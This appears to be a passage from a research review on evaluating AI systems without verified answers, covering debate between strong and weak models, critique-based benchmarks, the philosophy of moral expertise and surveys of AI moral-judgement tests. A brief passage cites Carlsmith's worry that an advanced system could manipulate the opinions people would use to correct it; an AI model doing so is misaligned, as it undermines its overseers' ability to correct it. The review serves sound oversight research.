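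Checking for contradictions gives only a minimum error rate, and the true rate may be much higher. For example, a system that reads every 60 sign as 80 never contradicts itself. JEV was at least 90% confident on only 3 of the 95 pairs where it changed its choice. Yet in a wider set of 3,744 verdicts with that much confidence, about 200 were wrong, so checking for contradictions would miss most confident errors.

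More sophisticated statistics cannot fully make up for the lack of verified answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary system on new, unlabelled data without an assumption about how the new data differ from the old. That assumption must be strong enough to determine how likely each answer is to be correct for each new input.

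Suppose a system has to tell 60 signs from 80 signs. In a test with 500 of each, it reads 450 of the 60s and 300 of the 80s correctly, so it answers "60" 650 times and "80" 350 times. On a new road, it answers "60" for 800 of 1,000 signs. There are at least two plausible explanations:

- The road has more 60 signs, and the system reads each kind as well as before. Then 800 of the signs are 60s. The system gets 720 of these right, along with 120 of the 200 80s, so its accuracy is 84%.
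- Each of its answers is as reliable as before, which means that 69% of its "60"s and 86% of its "80"s are right. Then its accuracy is about 73%.

The system's outputs are the same in both cases, so to choose between them the tester has to check some of the signs or know something about the road. If fog has changed how the signs look, both figures may be wrong. This helps explain why methods for predicting accuracy on unlabelled data had mixed results in *ODP-Bench*.

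### Helping people judge

People can sometimes judge an answer they could not have produced, especially with help from another model. "Sandwiching" tests how well this works. Non-experts use a model to answer questions too hard for them, and the tester compares their conclusions with experts' answers, which the non-experts never see. The name refers to the model's knowledge of the subject, which falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

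Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment in 2022. Participants answered exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. Those who could chat with an unreliable model did better than both people without it and the model alone. That model is long out of date, but the design is still a useful way to prepare for questions that no expert can answer. This relies on the assumption that a method that works when experts know the answer will also work when they don't.

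In debate, a model argues for an answer and another model can argue against it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with weaker models as judges. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic then said whether it agreed, and why. The judge decided whether the solution was correct, and the researchers checked that decision against hidden program tests or the puzzle's known solution. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer.

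The score, macro-F1, averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how much the critic improved the score and, in a reviewed set of the judge's correct verdicts, how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of relying on what it was told. The ranges cover versions with and without further rounds of argument.

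| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
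| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings, mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. Hearing only the proposer made judges more willing to approve solutions, right or wrong. Judges who went wrong on the puzzles mostly adopted the proposer's way of looking at the problem, while those who went wrong on the programming problems mostly took shortcuts.

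In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less after hearing from a critic, and tended to summarise its objection instead of testing it. People may well make the same mistake when they hear a confident second opinion.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this. The benefit also depends on the wording of the prompt, since a simpler prompt cut the gain for the first pairing in the table to 7.3 points. A developer still needs verified answers to check whether the critic is better than the judge.

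Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than further rounds of argument, so asking for one good criticism may be enough.

### Letting an answer stand until someone finds a flaw

Confirming a specific mistake is often much easier than confirming that an entire answer is right. A mathematician may be unable to check a 50-page proof but able to confirm in minutes that a counterexample refutes one of its steps. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, base a test on this difference. They call an answer "critique-resilient" if a given set of critics, working within a fixed budget, fails to find a flaw that a judge can confirm.

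Their procedure needs no answer key:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model tries to find a flaw in either, and a single confirmed flaw removes the question.
2. A second model answers the question. The question's author either accepts the answer or points to a specific problem, such as a mistake or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
3. Other models vote on whether the problem is real. If they are not unanimous, people decide, but they only have to consider that one claim.

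The results go into a version of the Rasch model that Kordi and colleagues used. An answer that stands counts as correct. In this version, a question's difficulty combines how hard its author's questions usually are with how much this one differs from them, so the formula ranks models on both answering and setting questions. Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models. The rankings were stable and correlated well with scores on ordinary benchmarks written by people. They also stayed much the same when weaker models replaced the human judges.

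A confirmed flaw shows that an answer is defective, provided the judges don't confirm false objections, but an answer that survives may still be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the critics find a flaw in 15 of them. Of the 85 answers that stand, 5 (about 6%) are wrong, and the tester can't count them. Planting known mistakes would give some idea of how many the critics miss, although planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones. If the critics share the answering model's misconceptions, they will miss the mistakes those misconceptions cause.

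The method suits questions where a wrong answer usually contains a short, checkable mistake, such as an algebra error, an input that makes a program fail, or a contradiction. Marro and colleagues say it is less suitable for subjective judgements, and for claims that something exists when nobody can produce an example. In mathematics, software that checks formal proofs can do much of the checking, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

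### Testing the substitutes themselves

A tester can reject an answer because of a contradiction or a confirmed flaw, and can rank systems by how often their answers survive the same critics. To find out how often the surviving answers are right, the tester needs verified cases, which should be as similar as possible to the questions the tester cares about.

The verified cases will usually be easier than the questions nobody can answer, so it helps to measure how the substitute's error rate changes with difficulty. If a jury approves 2% of wrong answers to easy questions and 20% of wrong answers to hard ones, the tester should expect it to approve at least 20% on even harder ones. A jury that does equally well at every difficulty tested deserves more trust, though it could still fail on harder questions.

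All of this requires some questions whose answers people have established independently. It is not obvious that any moral questions have such answers.

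## Can moral judgements be checked independently at all?

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but there seems to be no similar way to check a supposed moral expert, because the only obvious test of a moral judgement is another moral judgement. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem while asking whether it makes sense to take someone else's word on a moral question. A tester who wants an answer key for moral cases faces much the same problem.

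### Who could mark the answers?

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked the Princeton philosopher how anyone could identify a moral expert. McGrath compared ethics with skills such as weather forecasting and shoemaking. People who know no meteorology can see whether it rained as forecast, and people who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair is comfortable and lasts. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, reach different moral conclusions from different theories. We would have to use our own moral judgement to decide which of them is more reliable, so the check would not be independent.

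McGrath distinguishes two ways of relying on someone else's moral view. Deference is "impure" when, for example, students accept a history professor's opinion about which Nazi was the worst because the professor knows more about what each of them did. In "pure" deference, the adviser has no such advantage in factual knowledge. McGrath's example is a man who knows all the relevant facts about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but believes it is wrong because his wife says so. His reason seems odd, although nobody would find it odd if he turned left because his wife has a better sense of direction.

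McGrath turned this contrast into a puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and relying on those people should seem as normal as relying on a geographer. Relying on them doesn't seem normal, which might suggest that there are no such facts. McGrath does not accept that conclusion. She thinks pure deference is fine in principle and that the difficulty is identifying the experts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation. Deferring on a moral question resembles deferring to an equal, which would seem strange in any subject. Both explanations are compatible with the existence of moral facts.

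The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls the difficulty of finding moral experts the "credentials problem", and considers it insurmountable whether or not such experts exist. Anyone who could tell whether an expert's answers to hard moral questions were right would not need the expert. Cholbi also considers a stricter definition, under which experts must be motivated by their own advice, but this doesn't help non-experts recognise them. As McGrath remarks, doctors who smoke outside the hospital are still medical experts, and a philosopher who lived strictly by certain principles could still have the wrong ones.

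Pierson points out that people with poor moral judgement tend to pick advisers who share it. Similarly, if a tester marks an AI system's moral advice against their own opinions, the score measures agreement with the tester, and the system gets credit for sharing the tester's mistakes.

Formal qualifications do not solve the problem. Singer has proposed that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath replies that any student who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who meet every criterion still disagree. If two of them give opposite verdicts on 40% of yes-or-no cases, and every case has a right answer, their average error rate is at least 20%. Their qualifications do not show which of them makes more errors.

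### Evidence that is partly independent

David Enoch defends moral deference by arguing that people should try to reduce their risk of acting wrongly, and so should follow an adviser whose judgement is more reliable than their own. His argument may explain why deference is sometimes right, but it assumes that we already know who is more reliable.

McGrath suggests looking at how past disagreements turned out. Suppose you and a friend have disagreed about 20 moral questions, and after more experience and discussion you adopted the friend's view on 15 of them. It may then be reasonable to expect the friend to be right about the next one too. This is a real track record, but it still depends on your later moral judgements, so a friend who was merely persuasive could build up the same record.

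The same idea could apply to whole schools of thought. Jeremy Bentham took the suffering of animals seriously long before most people did, and John Stuart Mill argued early for women's rights. Both were utilitarians, and McGrath agrees that being ahead of their time on such issues counts in favour of utilitarianism. But a fair comparison would also need the records of Kantians and others, including each group's views that later generations rejected.

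Some evidence for moral judgements comes from outside moral opinion. McGrath mentions that unrest in a society is a sign of injustice. The sign is weak, because an unjust government may keep order by force. She concludes that such feedback is harder to get in ethics than in other subjects, but not completely unavailable.

McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge* contains a more surprising example, which Phillips (2020), in *Moral Knowledge*, a review of the book, sets out. You believe that some practice is seriously wrong, and you also believe that a certain person is too decent to do anything seriously wrong regularly. Then you find out that this person does it regularly. It may be reasonable to become less sure that the practice is wrong. For instance, suppose you began 90% sure. You think there is a 5% chance that such a person would do it regularly if it were wrong, and a 30% chance if it were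 acceptable. Your confidence should then drop to

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 60%.

So an ordinary observation can count against a moral belief. But as Phillips points out, it does so only through an assumption that connects the two, here that the person is decent. That assumption is itself a moral judgement. This kind of evidence can also mislead. McGrath notes that when a wrong practice is common, many otherwise good people take part in it, and their example makes it look acceptable.

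### What could "the right answer" mean?

Whether a moral answer key is possible seems to depend on what makes a moral answer right. Moral realists hold that moral claims describe facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, a moral case has a right answer much as a sign seen through fog does, and an answer key could be wrong even if everyone agreed with it.

A tester would still need a way to know the moral facts. *Epistemology Moral* (2014), an introduction to the subject, describes substantial arguments that there are no moral facts, or that we could not discover them if there were. It also notes that our confidence is weak evidence when other people are just as confident of the opposite. Williamson (2022) argues in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* that people know some moral truths, if there are any. Some philosophers object that moral properties have no effects and so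 cannot influence what we believe. Williamson replies that none of the main theories of knowledge requires a causal link. This may be a good defence of moral knowledge, but a tester also needs to know which moral beliefs amount to knowledge.

On other views, the right answer depends on what people would accept after good reflection. One method of reflection is to go back and forth between general principles and verdicts on particular cases, revising each until they fit together, a state philosophers call "reflective equilibrium". Constructivists such as Korsgaard hold that right answers come from correctly following a procedure of practical reasoning. One such procedure is to check whether everyone could act on the same principle. The principle "I will break promises when it suits me" fails because nobody would trust a promise if everyone acted on it.

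On these views, the tester could compare a system's answers with the conclusions of people who have had time, accurate information and good opposing arguments. But careful reflection can start from bad beliefs. McGrath imagines someone who starts out convinced that we must occasionally kill people at random. This person could make all their beliefs coherent and still not be justified in holding them. Phillips thinks reflective equilibrium works better as a standard for a whole society, whose members can correct one another, but accepts that the society might still be wrong.

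Relativists think moral truth depends on the values of a person or culture, so a test has to specify whose values it uses. Non-cognitivists think moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts, so they cannot be true or false in the ordinary way. On an early version of this view, "stealing is wrong" means something like "boo to stealing". A tester would then have no moral fact to look up, but could still check whether a system has the non-moral facts right, and whether its judgements are consistent and fit a stated set of attitudes. Modern non-cognitivists try to explain why people argue about morality as though it had correct answers, and many will call some moral claims true.

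### Does a moral benchmark need moral facts?

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark compares a system's outputs with correct answers. Anyone who builds one for ethics therefore assumes that there are moral facts and that people can know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, so AI researchers are not entitled to take them for granted.

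This argument supports only a weaker conclusion. If it is disputed whether there are knowable moral facts, then it is also disputed whether a benchmark can measure moral truth, but it does not follow that no benchmark can. Correct answers can also depend on people. Only human convention makes "recieve" a misspelling, yet spelling tests work well. Similarly, a tester could check whether a system correctly applies a hospital's confidentiality rules, even if there are no knowable moral facts.

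LaCroix and Luccioni would probably describe this as a test of values. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because values plainly belong to someone and researchers would have to say whose they mean. This is good advice for reporting results. Others can check the claim that a system follows a particular hospital's rules in 94% of cases, but calling the system "94% ethical" means assuming that the rules are right.

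They also object to two specific practices. Some researchers compare a system's choices with surveys of what people say a driverless car should do in an unavoidable crash, but it takes a further argument to show that the car ought to do what people say. Other researchers use moral dilemmas as test questions, although philosophers designed these to have no agreed answer. In one famous example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people say they would divert it, but most would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, even though the numbers are the same. Philosophers use the pair to find out why the cases seem different. Such dilemmas are a poor basis for an answer key, but we can learn little from them about whether easier moral questions could have one.

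Finally, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that moral benchmarks would fail even if there were moral facts, because no dataset can cover the world's endless rare situations. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee. But tests of driving systems have the same limitation and still help find failures.

### Is eyesight any different?

The comparison with the weather may exaggerate how independent ordinary checks are. A tester who walks up to a sign in fog to read it is using eyesight to check eyesight. Even an instrument has to be read using the senses. The second look is useful because the tester is now close enough that the fog, the likely cause of the first mistake, no longer obscures the sign.

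People check moral judgements this way too. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a teacher who worries about marking a disruptive student's paper too harshly, and asks a colleague with no grudge against the student what grade it deserves. McGrath recalls Montaigne's suggestion that people in a quarrel should ask a passing stranger to judge it. People can also return to a question when they are less tired or angry, or judge a case without knowing which party is their friend. McGrath (2004), in *Moral knowledge by perception*, argues that if we have any moral knowledge, we get some of it by perception.

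Moral judgement still differs from eyesight in two important ways. First, touch, instruments and the results of acting on what we see constantly correct our eyesight. A driver who misreads a speed limit may get a fine, but a society can treat people unjustly for centuries without any comparable sign of error. Second, people agree less about morality than about what they see. McGrath compares "slavery is unjust" with "1 + 1 = 2". Both seem obvious now, but many people in the past fully understood the first and thought it was false.

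Phillips replies that claims about reasons, such as that causing pain is a reason not to do something, are better examples of obvious moral truths than the claim that slavery is wrong. Even people who defended slavery would have found it hard to deny that causing pain is such a reason. This suggests that testers may find it easier to get a reliable list of the considerations that matter in a case than a reliable final verdict. Even that list could have gaps, since people have often failed to count the pain of outsiders.

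Checking moral judgements seems to differ only in degree from checking other answers when mistakes come from tiredness, bias or missing facts, because someone without those problems can review the judgement. The difference is much closer to one of kind when a whole culture shares a mistaken assumption, because asking more people from that culture adds little. Similarly, in Kohli's study, nine AI models that shared errors were worth only about two independent votes.

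### Is human intuition a good standard for hard cases?

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, argued in 2014 that judging difficult moral cases by what seems right is risky in unfamiliar situations. He compares fast moral reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in common conditions, and slow, deliberate reasoning to its manual mode. Our fast reactions come from evolution, culture and personal experience, and Greene thinks it would be a kind of miracle if they also worked well on problems that none of these had given us experience with. He recommends relying more on deliberate reasoning for such problems.

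Greene and colleagues had earlier varied the footbridge case. About three in ten people approved of pushing the man by hand, but about six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. The difference came from "personal force", meaning force from the pusher's own muscles, rather than from touch, since people disapproved about as often of pushing him with a pole. Greene thinks that personal force should make no moral difference, and that the reaction against pushing is therefore unreliable. Other philosophers might answer that both acts are wrong and the switch only makes the wrong harder to feel. The experiment shows that intuition responds to personal force, but deciding that this is a mistake takes a moral judgement.

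Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, replied that fast judgement is more flexible than the camera comparison suggests. In his view, emotions are part of a learning system that keeps updating its expectations from experience and can pick up patterns people cannot put into words. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, draws on a related tradition going back to Aristotle. Philosophers in this tradition think that good moral judgement depends on moral sensitivity, a practical skill for noticing which features of a situation matter and how. They compare it with playing jazz or translating a text. People learn it through guided practice, and no finite set of rules can replace it.

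Psychologists have studied when to trust fast judgement in other fields. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, known for work on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters' skilled intuitions, compared their views. They agreed that people develop reliable intuitions if their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they get good feedback. This accounts for much of the disagreement between Greene and Railton. A nurse who has talked to hundreds of frightened families gets feedback on whether a remark comforted or hurt them, so the nurse's quick sense of what would be cruel is probably strong evidence. The nurse has had no such practice with questions about digital copies of people, so a quick reaction to those is much weaker evidence. Deliberate reasoning is not an independent check either, because it has to start from some judgements about what matters.

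### Learning morality from examples

Graff mainly asks whether AI systems could reliably do the right thing even if they lack human feelings or understanding. He considers whether a robot that reminds an elderly patient to take medicine should tell the family if the patient refuses. A programmer might write a rule based on the medical risk, but the answer also depends on whether the patient can make rational decisions, whether the family is overbearing, and other factors that no finite list covers.

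A system that learns from examples does not need such a list, but it may learn the wrong rule. Suppose the patient must not eat gluten but sometimes forgets, and the robot learns from examples to step in when he orders ordinary bread. It may have learned to prevent harm from gluten, or only to react to anything that looks like bread. As with the two rules in the speed-sign example, both give the same results until a shop starts selling gluten-free bread. If the robot learned to react to anything that looks like bread, it will then interfere with a harmless choice.

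Graff thinks that people mostly avoid such mistakes because they share a biology and an upbringing, so they tend to see the point of an example. They can also explain a mistake to one another by asking "How would you feel?" or by giving a reason, and the reply is some evidence of whether the other person understood. More training data may not make up for the lack of these advantages. A moral situation can involve tone of voice and years of shared memories, which are hard to put into a training example, and new technology keeps creating situations that the old examples do not cover. Graff concludes that a system might in principle behave as well as a good person, but that we could not predict this from its past performance alone.

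Parts of the argument look dated. Graff writes that we cannot ask a neural network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view, but people can now ask a language model to do this and get a detailed reply. That reply is weaker evidence than a person's would be, because the model may have learned what a considerate answer sounds like without using those considerations when it acts. Success on familiar cases also often carries over to new ones, as Miller and colleagues found with images, so the fact that a model could learn the wrong lesson does not show that it is likely to. A tester has to check for this in cases where the right and wrong lessons lead to different actions.

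The bread example is also easier to check than most moral questions. The label shows whether the bread contains gluten, and hardly anyone thinks the robot should stop a patient from buying harmless food. Graff limits the argument to mistakes as judged by widely accepted standards and sets aside cases where people dispute the standards.

### When there may be no correct way to go on

In the January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith considers cases that those standards don't cover. AI systems will have to apply human concepts to situations that people have never considered. Carlsmith thinks that philosophers do something similar when they test a theory of knowledge or right action on strange cases. Our existing judgements resemble training data, and they may not determine how to judge new cases.

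One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this question. Different values lead to different verdicts, and different ways of refining the same values may do so too. People can still care a great deal about which approach an AI system takes, because one way of reasoning is, in some sense, their own. They may not be able to describe it exactly, and it may differ from person to person.

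If Carlsmith is right, an AI system could reason without factual or logical error and still extend a concept in a way the people it serves would reject. Testers would then have to compare its answer with what particular people would endorse on reflection, and specify which people. Carlsmith regards this as unusually difficult to evaluate. Forecasters eventually learn what happened, but in ethics "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". We can find out where people come to agree, but their agreement alone doesn't show whether they are right.

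The reflection would also have to be independent of the AI system being tested. If people form their considered view while talking to the system, it can influence the answer key, as an X-ray does when surgeons use it to decide whether to operate. Carlsmith is especially worried about manipulation. An advanced system needs a concept of manipulation that people would accept even in cases they cannot follow, and a system that gets this wrong could change the opinions people would use to correct it.

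He does not think every such question is urgent. Much dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about one's motives, is easy to classify as bad without sophisticated philosophy. AI systems that are unsure can often ask people, and many philosophical mistakes do little lasting harm.

### Obscured and contested moral cases

Moral cases can be hard for two reasons. In an obscured moral case, the relevant facts are hard to notice, but the verdict is clear once someone notices them. In a contested moral case, informed and careful people disagree even when the facts are plain.

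Suppose a nurse asks an AI system whether to discuss a patient's diagnosis with his daughter. His record shows that he agreed to share information with his family, but according to a later note, in the middle of a long page about his meals, he has withdrawn this permission for his daughter because she has been taking his money. If the system misses the note and recommends telling her, a tester can show that this is a mistake, because the patient can confirm the note and a utilitarian and a Kantian would very likely agree on what to do.

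Now suppose the patient has a serious hereditary disease, his daughter may have inherited it, and early treatment could save her life. He understands all this and still forbids the staff to tell her. People who know all the same facts may still disagree about whether her safety outweighs his right to confidentiality, and checking the record more closely would not settle the question.

Obscured cases are probably common in practice. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* reports that much ethical uncertainty in hospitals comes from uncertainty about facts, such as whether a patient is in pain, can make decisions, or still wants what an old document says. It also argues that a clinical ethicist can be competent without holding the correct moral theory, and describes a department whose members hold different theories.

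One way to tell obscured cases from contested ones is to state the hidden facts plainly and see whether the disagreement disappears. If 20 nurses split 11 to 9 on the original record but 19 of them agree after someone points out the note, the case was mostly obscured. If they still split 11 to 9, it is probably contested. Some cases are both, since uncovering a fact can reveal a disagreement that nobody had noticed.

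Agreement about the plain version does not prove that the verdict is true, since slavery was once widely accepted. In a check on an obscured case, the facts can be supported fully independently, but the verdict rests on a moral judgement that nearly everyone accepts. Realists and non-cognitivists can both use such a test, because they can agree that the system missed the note without settling what makes the verdict right. For contested cases, a tester can check whether the system's answer is factually correct, covers the main considerations and acknowledges disagreement, but has no comparable basis for marking the verdict right or wrong.

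## What do current tests of AI moral judgement measure?

Most current tests of AI moral judgement measure how often a system agrees with people about short case descriptions in which someone has already picked out the facts that matter. A high score shows that the system can match those people's verdicts on such cases, but it is much weaker evidence that the system would notice a crucial fact by itself, such as a note in a long medical record withdrawing permission to talk to a patient's daughter. Some newer tests are designed to measure whether a system notices such facts, or to compare the reasons behind the verdicts, but their answer keys also have problems.

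### Matching people's verdicts

Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, one of the best-known tests, in 2021. It has more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, welfare and everyday morality. In the everyday morality section, a system reads a description of what someone did and decides whether it was clearly wrong. Paid workers wrote the short descriptions, and other workers checked the labels. The longer descriptions came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers kept only posts on which at least 95% of voters agreed.

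ETHICS excludes ambiguous dilemmas because a question that splits people evenly has no agreed label to score against. It therefore avoids LaCroix and Luccioni's objection to using trolley problems as test questions. A high score means that a system, given a plain description of a situation, recognises what nearly everyone in a particular group of English speakers agrees on.

The "hard" test set in ETHICS consists of questions that small language models tended to get wrong, not harder moral dilemmas. The researchers chose them this way to remove questions that a system could answer from superficial clues in the wording. On everyday moral questions, ALBERT-xxlarge, one of the best models they trained, got 85.1% right in the ordinary test set but 59.0% in the hard one, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3, which had seen only a few examples, dropped much less, from 73.3% to 66.0%. So the hard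 set was hardest for models trained in much the same way as those used to select it. Sets chosen this way also tend to collect mislabelled questions, as ImageNet-Hard did.

In the same year, Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts in its own words. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements from ordinary people, some of them taken from ETHICS. It could judge some combinations of actions and circumstances that it had probably not seen. For example, it judged that killing a bear to save your child is acceptable, but exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is wrong. Crowd workers accepted 92.1% of its answers, but when the public tried it, it also approved of genocide if that made everybody happy.

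Crowd workers supplied the training judgements and also marked Delphi's answers, so the 92.1% measures how well Delphi predicted what such people would accept. Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi presented a description of some people's opinions as advice about what to do. They also argued that averaging crowd workers' opinions gives the majority view unwarranted authority, and that the workers may not represent the people the answers affect. As with the surveys about driverless cars, inferring what is right from what people say requires a further argument.

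Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, make a similar point with an analogy from mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. If those answers were used as the answer key, the system would score 100% without being good at maths.

### Small changes to a scenario

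Researchers can test whether a system has learned more than the wording of typical answers by changing a scenario slightly. Some changes should alter the verdict, and Emelin and colleagues built such changes into Moral Stories, a 2021 collection of 12,000 short stories. Each story gives a social norm, a situation, one action that follows the norm and another that breaks it. In one version of the test, they held back the stories whose two actions had nearly the same wording and used them for testing. Classifiers were less accurate on these stories than when the data was divided in more ordinary ways, presumably because words like "steal" or "help" no longer indicated the answer.

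Other changes should not affect a model's verdict. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman in which models outperformed people on an ethics dataset but reversed their verdicts after simple rewording that preserved the moral content. In 2026, Shaw and colleagues added short, irrelevant emotional stories before moral scenarios. Zhu and Lazar report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that these stories could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity.

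Testers need both changes that should leave the verdict the same and changes that should reverse it. A system that judges every action to be wrong will pass every test of the first kind, and a system that changes its verdict whenever the case changes may do well on the second.

### What a survey of 69 papers found

Researchers have built many moral tests since ETHICS. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated language models' moral competence. The table gives some of the survey's counts. A paper can appear in more than one row.

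| What the papers did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd or expert opinion | 52 | 75% |
| Checked whether verdicts were consistent | 28 | 41% |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Tested how models weigh or identify morally relevant features | 23 | 33% |
| Checked whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 | 15% |
| Tested whether models know when they need more information | 3 | 4% |

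In nearly all the papers, someone had already selected the relevant facts and presented them to the model, which Snoswell and colleagues call "moral packaging". The one possible exception placed agents in text adventure games, where they had to act on whatever the game described. Snoswell and colleagues compare packaging to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. The figure is rhetorical, since nobody has measured how much of moral judgement consists of noticing the relevant facts. In practice, though, a nurse who types "the patient has withdrawn his permission to tell his daughter" into a chatbot has already done the difficult part, which is noticing that the permission matters.

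The survey also found that no paper had tested whether a model's stated justification was what actually led to its verdict.

### Should moral tests give up on correct answers?

Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to move away from scoring models against ground truth. They argue mainly that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so there is often no single answer to score against.

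The second argument is that combining many people's opinions does not solve this problem, because different methods of combining them give different results and the outcome can be incoherent. Suppose three nurses agree that staff should keep a diagnosis secret if it is a private matter and the family is safe without knowing. The first nurse thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks the matter is private but the family is not safe, and the third thinks the family is safe but the matter is not private. Two of the three therefore think the matter is private, and two think the family is safe, but two also think staff should tell the family. An answer key based on majority votes would contradict a rule that all three nurses accept.

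One proposal is to test whether a model is reasonable rather than whether its answers are correct. Under this proposal, a reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, backs them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked how people with different moral views could cooperate. Lazar adds in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that testers can use this approach without assuming that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers.

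For contested cases, such as whether to warn a daughter about a hereditary disease, this seems right, because scoring a model's verdict against the majority view would mostly measure whether the model shares the majority's values.

The argument is much weaker for clear cases. If 19 of 20 nurses agree once they have seen the note withdrawing permission, any sensible way of combining their opinions gives the same verdict. A complex case can also be clear, because a 200-page record may contain one fact that settles the matter. Snoswell and colleagues call ground truth unattainable "in general, outside of extreme cases", but the exception should probably also cover ordinary mistakes that hardly anyone would defend, such as telling the daughter despite the note.

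Their own proposal also needs an answer key, though one that accepts several answers. Someone has to decide which verdicts are unacceptable before anyone can check whether a model's verdicts fall within the acceptable range. Testing for consistency cannot replace the answer key, because a model that always ignores patients' wishes is consistent. The survey is not entirely clear about how much work of this kind exists, since it counts ten papers that assess whether verdicts fall within acceptable limits but later describes the question as "still untouched".

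The objection to ground-truth scores is a good reason to leave contested cases out of an accuracy figure, but clear cases can still be scored.

### Can models notice what matters?

Kilov and colleagues tried to measure moral sensitivity directly. They gave people and models the same scenarios and asked them to do five things:

1. List the morally relevant features.
2. Divide 100 points among the features according to their importance.
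3. Explain why each feature matters.
4. Reach an overall judgement.
5. Say what further information would help.

The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research, most of them almost unchanged. Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) answered them, as did 22 people without training in philosophy, who each took three scenarios. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

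The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, which the models could not have seen in training. The researchers took an unpublished collection of 351 stories and had GPT-4o rewrite 30 of them to remove morally loaded language. A moral philosopher chose the best 12. These stories mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. The researchers also added a group of professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges.

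The Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into scores. It has the same formula as the Rasch model but compares the skill of two answerers instead of a model's ability and a question's difficulty. The people without philosophical training have a skill, β, of 0. On the first task, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 in the first experiment, so its answer had a 58% chance of beating one of theirs. The table converts the other results for that task in the same way. A dash means the difference from people was not statistically significant.

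| Chance of beating a person's answer at identifying relevant features | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | Not included | – |

On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks, and each did significantly better on at least one. On the new scenarios, three models were worse than people at identifying the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing them. The models did not differ significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at spotting missing information. This pattern fits the idea that the models could reason about relevant facts but were worse at finding them.

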